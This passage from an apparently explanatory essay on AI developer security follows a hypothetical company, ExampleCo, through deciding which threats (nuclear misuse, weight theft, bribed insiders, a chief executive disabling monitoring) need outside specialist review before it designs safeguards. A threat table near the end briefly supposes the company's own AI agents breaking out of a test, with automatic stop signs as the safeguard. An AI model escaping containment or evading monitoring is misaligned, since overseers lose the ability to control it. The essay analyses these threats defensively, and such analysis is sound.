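Developers can also warn each other. In March 2025 the member companies of the Frontier Model Forum signed an agreement to share information about flaws in their models, threats to them and dangerous capabilities, according to the forum's *FMF Information Sharing*. This works for attackers that several companies have seen, such as the owners of false accounts. It can't replace an intelligence agency, because the members can share only what they have noticed.

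Government red teams sometimes test for longer than commercial teams, which typically take two or three months. CISA's team spent eight months testing one federal agency's defences much as a foreign state would. These exercises test systems that already exist, but ExampleCo can use other organisations' results before it builds. In 2023, the National Security Agency and CISA published the weaknesses that their teams found most often in large organisations. ExampleCo may have difficulty getting a government team of its own, because CISA's team had lost staff by early 2025 and military teams are in high demand.

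### Vetting and monitoring staff

Threats from employees need legal review before design. A system that reads every employee's messages and checks their debts might catch a thief, but whether ExampleCo may run it depends on privacy and employment law. In California, for instance, an employer can't ask about criminal history on an initial job application.

A government can do some of the background checks so that the company never sees the file. Under a scheme that has since expired, US chemical plants had to submit the names of people with access to be checked against a terrorism watchlist. The scheme found at least ten people with suspected links to terrorism who had sought access to a plant. Mitch and colleagues suggest a similar check for sensitive jobs at AI companies, with the agency telling the company only whether the person passed or failed.

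This protects privacy but makes mistakes harder to correct. Databases contain old and incomplete records. If a check wrongly failed 1% of innocent people, screening all 900 of ExampleCo's staff would fail about nine of them, and none would know why. A wrongly flagged engineer may lose a career, which is a much greater harm than the few minutes a reviewer spends on a wrongly flagged conversation. ExampleCo should therefore check only the 60 people with access to the weights, and ask the agency how someone can appeal.

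Full security clearances would give a more thorough check, but only US citizens can get them, and the agency that processes them has a backlog. A tailored check could cover foreign researchers, though the government would first need new legal powers.

Watchlists would also miss many insiders. They list people linked to terrorism, foreign spies or serious crime, so an engineer like Linwei Ding, who took Google's files while building his own business, might well have passed a check against one. A reviewer with no stake in the vetting programme is more likely to point this out than the team that designed it.

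### When the suspect is in charge

A design team that answers to the chief executive doesn't necessarily lack knowledge, so here the reviewer's main qualification is independence.

There is no documented case of an AI developer getting specialist review of the threat from its own chief executive before designing its safeguards. The nearest example is the Government Accountability Office's criticism of the design basis threat, the list of threats that US nuclear plants must be able to defend against. The regulator's own staff would have found that criticism much harder to make. But the office reviewed a list that already existed, so the example is better evidence for independent review than for review before design.

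Vetting shareholders is a particular gap. Mitch and colleagues include the vetting of investors and other people of influence among the measures that lack a detailed standard. A reviewer checking whether a foreign government backs a large investor will therefore have to decide what information to ask for, and asking is much easier before the investor has bought the shares.

### Eight threats to ExampleCo

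The table applies the five tests to eight threats and shows what ExampleCo can do before the reviewer answers.

| Threat | Reason to send it out | Reviewer | Meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| A customer seeks help with a nuclear weapon | Dangerous details | Nuclear agency | Refuse detailed questions about weapon design |
| A customer uses the planned image feature to make abuse material | Illegal test | Lawyer, then an authorised tester | Screen the training images and hold back the feature |
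| A foreign intelligence service steals the weights | Secret facts | Security agency | Avoid signing a long lease |
| A criminal group bribes an engineer | Rights, but only for vetting and monitoring | Employment and privacy lawyers | Require two approvals for exports |
| The chief executive has the monitoring switched off | Suspect in charge | Someone the outside directors appoint | Copy the logs to a system that the chief executive doesn't control |
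| ExampleCo's own agents break out of a test | Suspect in charge, if the people who want the test also decide when to stop it | Someone outside that team | Stop runs automatically on agreed signs |
| A rival harvests answers through false accounts | None | None | Design now, and compare notes with other developers |
| A gang sends phishing emails to staff | None | None | Design now |

The tests should apply to each safeguard as well as to each threat. In the bribed engineer case, ExampleCo can require a second approval immediately because this affects nobody's private life, but a plan to search employees' bank records needs specialist review first.

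An entry can also change. If the false accounts turn out to belong to a laboratory controlled by a foreign state, an intelligence agency may know what else that state is trying. Reviewers add to the list too, because anyone who sees the model, the building plans or the names of the 60 becomes an insider. ExampleCo should therefore send each reviewer only what they need to answer their question.

### Objections

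**Review slows the work.** The nuclear agency tested for a year before Anthropic could build its classifier, and a company racing its rivals may not want to wait. Leaving aside harm to outsiders, waiting is worthwhile when

p × R > D

where *p* is the chance that the review changes the plan, *R* the cost of changing it later and *D* the cost of the delay. Suppose there is a 25% chance that advice would change ExampleCo's building, rebuilding would cost $40 million, and three months' delay costs $3 million. The expected saving is $10 million, so ExampleCo should wait. If rewriting a filter costs $200,000, the expected saving is only $50,000, so it should build the filter now and improve it when the advice arrives. Possible harm to outsiders is a reason to wait longer, or to keep the feature off the market until the review is done. The formula doesn't apply to illegal tests, where ExampleCo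 has to wait however much it costs.

**Secrecy hides mistakes.** If the nuclear agency left an important warning sign off its list, Anthropic's staff probably couldn't tell, and the public can't check either the list or the test conversations. The UK scheme has a similar weakness. Parliament votes on the regulations, but according to the memorandum, decisions to authorise a particular tester go through no parliamentary procedure. This is a real drawback, though parts of the work can still be open. Anthropic learned of the false alarms from its own traffic without seeing anything secret, and published them. ExampleCo can ask each reviewer how confident they are, have a second cleared expert look at the same question, and publish who reviewed what even if it can't publish the answer. The UK government could likewise publish the names of authorised testers and their conditions.

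Specialists have a reason to exaggerate the threat they study, because their agencies benefit when it seems urgent. *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (Axios, 2024) quotes an NNSA official who said the agency's expertise was "uniquely situated" for this kind of testing. That may be true, but the agency also has a budget to defend, and Anthropic had its own reason to publicise the partnership. The article that Briefly summarises makes the sceptical case that the basic science is 80 years old and that North Korea built a bomb without a chatbot's help.

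North Korea succeeded as a state after decades of effort, so its success doesn't settle whether a model could help a smaller group. Specialists' concern doesn't settle that either. ExampleCo can reduce specialists' bias by asking them narrow questions. The nuclear agency is the right body to judge which answers would save a weapon-maker time, and how much, but it has no special insight into what share of ExampleCo's budget should go to nuclear threats. ExampleCo should decide that itself after comparing all the reviewers' answers. It should also ask each reviewer what evidence would make them less worried, and treat the views of any who can't name some with some caution.
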